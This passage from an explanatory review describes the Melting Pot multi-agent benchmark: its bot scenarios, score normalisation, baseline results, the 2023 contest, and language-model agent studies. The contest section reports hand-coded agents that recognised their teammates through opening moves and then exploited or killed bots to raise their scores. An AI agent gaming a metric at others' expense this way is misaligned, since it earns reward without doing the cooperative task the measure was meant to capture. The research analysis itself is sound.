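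In scenario 4, one focal agent joins four bots that flail and one that paddles. It could try a different partner in each race until it finds the paddler. If it can always get the partner it wants, this takes three races on average and leaves it with the paddler for six of the eight. It would do better to watch the other boats during the first race, because the paddler is easy to recognise by its rowing and the agent can join it from the second race on. Counting the one-in-five chance of picking the paddler at the start, the agent would row with it in 7.2 races on average. An agent that picked at random every time would average 1.6.

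### Bots that do nothing as controls

Some scenarios help explain the score in another. In scenario 2 of Territory: Rooms, eight focal agents share the map with a bot that does nothing. They can easily remove it and take its land, but whoever does so may then have too much to defend, which could tempt the neighbours to invade and start a wider conflict.

A good score in scenario 2 could mean that the agents handled the situation well or that they never noticed the idle bot. Scenario 3 helps separate these explanations by placing one focal agent among eight idle bots, where it could claim almost everything. If a population does well in scenario 2 but poorly in scenario 3, it probably just failed to respond to the opportunity. Territory: Inside Out has a similar pair of scenarios.

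### Do artificial partners tell us about people?

The main objection to these tests is that the partners are bots, not people. The designers scripted the bots or shaped their rewards, and an agent that can handle a bot that follows one simple rule may still fail with a person who gets bored, changes plans or holds a grudge. This matters because Leibo and colleagues wanted agents to cope with unfamiliar individuals "who may well be human".

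Melting Pot 2.0 justifies using bots mainly by the effort they save and the variety they add, since new bots turn an existing game into new tests. As learning algorithms improve, designers can use them to build better bots. Bots also make failures easier to interpret. The Territory controls, for example, work because the designers know that the bots will do nothing, which they couldn't guarantee with human players.

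Researchers can also test agents with people, but this takes more effort. For *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), researchers recruited 114 people online to play a cooking game with trained agents. Each participant needed a tutorial and practice, played with agents from every training method, and earned 10 cents per dish served. Such a study measures cooperation with people directly, but researchers have to recruit participants again to test new agents.

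People have also played a version of Clean Up, though only with one another. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied 120 people in groups of five. Players were either anonymous or able to tell one another apart and see how much each had recently cleaned. The identifiable groups cleaned more, collected more apples and relied more on taking turns. Artificial agents with an added motive to protect their reputation showed the same pattern.

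These results give some support to the turn-taking bots in scenarios 2 and 3, although people didn't follow a fixed 200-step schedule. People also cleaned more when they could track who had contributed, whereas the reciprocators' rule depends only on how many others are cleaning. Hughes and colleagues noted that nobody had previously checked learning agents' behaviour in Clean Up against human players, even though many studies had used the game.

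No study seems to compare agents' Melting Pot scores with how well the same agents cooperate with people. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that an agent's effect on the bots' rewards could indicate its effect on humans, but they didn't test this with human players.

Researchers who work on cooking games still treat results with artificial partners and results with people separately. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports separate evaluations with AI partners, models that imitate people, and real people. In October 2026, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* described artificial partners with limits on perception and movement based on human physiology. These partners behaved somewhat like real players but varied less. A planned study will test whether agents that rank highly with artificial partners also rank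 highly with people.

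## How agents were scored and how well they did

Agapiou and colleagues trained three algorithms on the new substrates to show what ordinary learning methods could do in 2022. ACB (actor-critic baseline) is a well-established general method in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. V-MPO, a more recent general method, used the same network with a different learning rule. OPRE, designed for games with several learners, picks one of 16 broad responses to what the other players are doing, then chooses actions to carry it out.

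The team also trained *prosocial variants*, in which each agent learned from the group's average reward instead of its own. They trained each algorithm three times per substrate, and each agent trained for a billion steps. They tuned the algorithms' settings on a few substrates without using the test scores. They described the results as a rough guide to how off-the-shelf methods perform, not the best that each algorithm could do.

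### Turning returns into scores

Rewards differ so much in size between games that raw returns are hard to compare. Agapiou and colleagues therefore rescaled them within each scenario:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$R$ is an agent's focal per-capita return (the mean reward of the focal players), and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns that any agent achieved in that scenario, so scores range from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best.

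The intended lower bound for scores was a random agent, which ignores what it sees. The intended upper bound was an *exploiter*, an agent trained for up to a billion steps on the test scenario itself.

In eleven scenarios, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. The ACB exploiter also failed in five scenarios of the two-player Running with Scissors, so an OPRE exploiter that did well there replaced it. If the exploiter fails, an ordinary agent can set the top of the scale and so score 1 without playing well.

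Leibo and colleagues had the same problem in 2021 and gave two reasons for it. Agents that train with each other face opponents that improve at about the same pace, whereas an exploiter faces skilled bots from its first episode. Exploiters also pursue only their own reward, which works badly in games such as Clean Up, where the focal agents have to cooperate. They suggested that exploiters that share their rewards might give a better upper bound.

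In one type of Collaborative Cooking scenario, the random agent beat every other agent because it stayed out of a competent bot's way, while the trained agents obstructed the bot.

### Why Coins scores look too good

In Coins, two players collect coins in a room, and each coin is equally likely to be either player's colour. A player gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Both players steadily gain points if each takes only its own colour, but their gains and losses roughly cancel out if both take every coin they can.

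The random agent's return was a large negative number, which made every other agent look good. Suppose, with invented figures, that the random agent gets −200, a trained agent gets 0 and the best agent gets 5. The trained agent's score is:

$$\frac{0 - (-200)}{5 - (-200)} = \frac{200}{205} \approx 0.98$$

If the random agent had got −5, the same trained agent would have scored 0.5. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none of them had learned to cooperate, despite their high scores.

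### The 2022 results

ACB had the highest average score, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. In 2021 the order was V-MPO, OPRE, and then A3C, an earlier version of ACB. The 2021 ranking was based on only one training run per substrate. The three algorithms had done about equally well in mixed-motive games that year, and V-MPO's advantage came from competitive games.

Agapiou and colleagues thought ACB had moved ahead mainly because of PopArt, a network layer that rescales the learning signal so that the same settings work for games with large and small rewards. Only V-MPO had this layer in 2021, but all three agents had it in 2022. However, they didn't report testing ACB without PopArt on the new suite, and the scenarios and computing setup had also changed. They suspected that OPRE struggled in large games because their version averaged its information about the other players.

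Prosocial variants did worse on average than self-interested agents. When everyone shares the reward, an agent gets little information about which of its actions helped, and it can earn reward while others do the work. Prosocial agents can also be easy to exploit. In the 2021 versions of Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial variants of OPRE and A3C did about as well in training as the ordinary ones but scored closer to random in the tests. They had trained only with cooperative partners and had not learned how to respond to defectors.

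Only prosocial agents did significantly better than random in Clean Up. They also did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, and two of the Commons Harvest games. Agapiou and colleagues concluded that to do well across the whole suite, an algorithm would need to balance self-interest and concern for others according to the situation.

All the algorithms scored close to random in Collaborative Cooking, Running with Scissors and Capture the Flag, a team game.

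The low cooking scores are partly a result of how the team trained the agents. To earn anything, players have to fill a pot with tomatoes, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, and beginners rarely complete all these steps by chance. Earlier studies of similar games usually gave agents pseudorewards in training to guide them. Melting Pot 2.0 supports pseudorewards, but the team left them off to train agents the same way in every game. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well agents that can cook would adapt to an unfamiliar partner.

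### When a high score comes at others' expense

Because the main score leaves out the bots' rewards, an agent can raise its score by exploiting them. In one Coins scenario, the bot takes only coins of its own colour, whatever the focal agent does. The focal agent maximises its score by taking every coin, including those that earn it 1 and cost the bot 2, even though taking those coins reduces the two players' total reward. The score also doesn't measure whether the focal players share their rewards fairly.

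Both versions of Melting Pot suggest secondary measures for the effect on the bots. One is the bots' own mean return. The other is the equality of their returns, which Leibo and colleagues defined as:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |r_i - r_j|}{2m \sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i}$$

Here $m$ is the number of bots and $r_i$ is the return of bot $i$, with negative returns counted as zero. $Q$ is 1 if all the bots earn the same. If two bots earn 10 and 30, the fraction is 40/160, so $Q$ is 0.75. The 2021 paper gives 0 as the value when only one bot earns anything, but the formula gives $1/m$, which is close to 0 only in large groups.

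Leibo and colleagues applied both measures to the 2021 agents, leaving out purely competitive games and scenarios where focal agents outnumbered bots. The bots usually earned more with prosocial agents, and their rewards were usually at least as equal. In Chicken, prosocial agents greatly increased the bots' average return but made the bots' returns slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a prosocial player to exploit. Both measures cover only the bots, so measuring fairness among the focal players would require applying the equality formula to their returns as well.

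### The 2023 contest

Trivedi and colleagues, who organised the Melting Pot Contest at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference, tried to choose tests that wouldn't reward antisocial behaviour. They used only scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while also promoting *social welfare*, which they defined as the total reward of all players, including bots. Cooperation was therefore possible, but it didn't always earn an agent the most reward. One public scenario, for example, put focal agents among Prisoner's Dilemma bots that always cooperate, where an agent gets more reward by defecting.

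The contest used four substrates: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms and the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. It attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams and ran in three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Teams | Teams above the best 2.0 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | 22 public | 73 | 8 |
| **Practice** | 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios | 23 | 8 |
| **Final** | All 51 held-out scenarios | 23 | 8 |

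The organisers rescaled the scores using the best and worst 2.0 baselines, so a score above 1 meant a team had beaten the best baseline. In the final, each team could enter up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best of these counted.

The held-out scenarios addressed the weakness of a public test set. Contestants couldn't see the new bots or their code, and the organisers ran the submitted agents on contest servers. But for ten days in the practice phase, teams could adjust their agents after seeing scores on 12 of the scenarios that later counted in the final. The organisers also suspected that the held-out scenarios were too similar to the public ones. They have since published the held-out scenarios, so another contest would need new ones.

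Google DeepMind corrected the two faulty contest scenarios in version 2.4.0, but the published ranking came from the original set, which contained only 50 different tests.

#### How the winners played

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training an agent, and improved the rules by watching how they performed. The other teams that beat the best baseline used methods including reinforcement learning with adjusted rewards and a mixture of reinforcement learning and imitation.

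In Territory, the winning agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the beam that claims walls. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a bot. They then claimed land and attacked any bots they could reach, while avoiding the squares the bots could hit. Another of the top six teams also used opening moves to recognise its own agents. For Allelopathic Harvest, it planned to have its agents identify themselves by turning blue. However, the team had mixed up red and blue in its software and noticed only on the last day.

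In Clean Up, the winning agents lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners, and the others on the wall went to pick apples. The cleaners joined them once they had seen enough other players in the water. This worked well with bots that clean when others do, because the agents could prompt the bots to start cleaning and then leave the work to them.

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the bots with low returns, especially if the teams had hand-coded their agents. In one Territory recording, two focal agents killed the only bot and divided the land between them. The organisers had expected learning agents not to exploit the difference between focal players and bots, but hadn't allowed for people hand-coding agents to do so. The two highest-ranked teams also did very well in a few substrates and very badly in others. The organisers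 concluded that future contests should rank teams on each substrate separately, use more varied tests and include several measures of social welfare.

#### Did the best teams cooperate better?

The organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to need, then used these labels to compare eight submissions. The winner did worst of the eight in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did well in visitor scenarios and in scenarios that required defence or flexibility. A submission near the bottom of the ranking did best in Allelopathic Harvest.

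In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined the contest data in more detail. They modelled a submission's expected score in each scenario as the product of seven numbers, one for each demand a scenario could make, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. If the scenario made a demand, the number was the submission's estimated ability to meet it. Otherwise it was the submission's *base chance*, a single number for how well it did when a demand was absent. For example, suppose a submission has a base chance of 0.9 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6. If a scenario makes none of the demands, its expected score is $0.9^7$, or about 0.48. If the scenario requires only reciprocity, its expected score is $0.9^6 \times 0.6$, or about 0.32.

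Higher-scoring submissions had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues inferred that the higher-scoring submissions may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperative abilities didn't matter.

That explanation fits the winner's tactics, but the ability estimates are uncertain. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, and others always appeared together, so the researchers couldn't separate their effects. They also kept only the demands associated with lower scores, and profiled only the submissions whose scores the model predicted reasonably well.

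### Language models in the 2.0 scenarios

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, tested an agent based on the language model GPT-4 in 30 of the 2.0 scenarios. The agent writes down several guesses about another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and uses each one to predict that player's next choice. A correct prediction gives a reward $r$ of 1 and a wrong one gives −1. The agent then updates the value $V$ of the guess:

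$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

Once a guess reaches a value of 0.7, the agent relies on it to plan its moves. A guess that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to get there, which raise its value to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. If the guess later starts to fail, its value drops and the agent looks for a better one.

The table compares this agent's results with the 2022 results for OPRE. The averages are simple means of the scenario results that Cross and colleagues reported.

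| Substrate | GPT-4 agent's average reward | OPRE's average reward | Scenarios where the GPT-4 agent did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running with Scissors, two players** | 44.9 | 0.0 | 9 of 9 |
| **Running with Scissors, eight players** | 14.3 | 0.3 | 6 of 8 |
| **Collaborative Cooking: Asymmetric** | 518.0 | 40.0 | 3 of 3 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, two players** | 40.8 | 48.8 | 2 of 10 |

The GPT-4 agent had important advantages over OPRE. It received a text description of the map and an explanation of the rules, and ordinary software planned its routes, while OPRE had to learn everything from images and rewards. These advantages especially affect the cooking comparison, because the GPT-4 agent knew how the kitchen worked and OPRE had never learned to make soup.

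In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the GPT-4 agent often identified its partner's strategy but wasted time walking to distant resources. It did better than OPRE when its partner played tit-for-tat or defected until punished. The researchers ran only five episodes per scenario, and a 1,000-step episode of Running with Scissors cost about $10 and took 45 minutes. These results are from a 2023 version of GPT-4, so they don't show what current language models can do.

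In the same study, agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, overfit to their training partner. They earned an average of 244 in the kitchen with a skilled partner and nothing with one that stood still. A player in this kitchen can make soup alone, but the agents had learned to do only part of the job.

*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) also used trained bots, but in a custom test. It put three language-model agents and two bots in Commons Harvest and let the agents move twice as often as the bots, so its results aren't comparable with standard Melting Pot scores.

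### Studies that use the games without the tests

Many researchers use Melting Pot's games but not its unfamiliar partners. In *CoDreamer*, Toledo and Prorok (2024) trained agents that learn a model of the game and exchange information. They used Daycare, Coop Mining and two cooking games, and gave all players the same total reward. After only 500,000 steps of training, their agents did better than versions that couldn't communicate. Toledo and Prorok deliberately left out the test scenarios, which pair agents with strangers, so this is evidence of better teamwork only among agents that trained together.

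Newer software has made such training much faster. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine of the games to run on graphics processors. A billion steps of Coins took about 3 hours, compared with 150 or 1,300 hours for the original game, depending on the training software. A single copy of the new Coins is slower than the original, but one graphics processor can run thousands of copies at once.

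SocialJax's training results support the idea that agents should balance their own interests with those of others. In Clean Up, self-interested agents earned nothing, agents that shared all rewards equally earned 970, and agents that valued another player's reward half as much as their own earned 1,780. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some self-interest made it easier for agents to learn which of their actions had led to rewards. SocialJax doesn't include Melting Pot's held-out bots, so these results don't show whether such agents would also do better with unfamiliar partners.

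Other recent studies have used the games for different purposes. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trained agents on five games and tested them on a sixth, whereas the standard protocol tests agents only on games they trained on. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) used three games to check whether one network could play ten distinct characters. A classifier matched behaviour to the right character 56% to 69% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

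The contest organisers planned a successor for language-model agents using Concordia, a text-based simulation tool. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) keeps Melting Pot's separation between substrate and background population, and tests agents both as a majority and as a minority among unfamiliar players.
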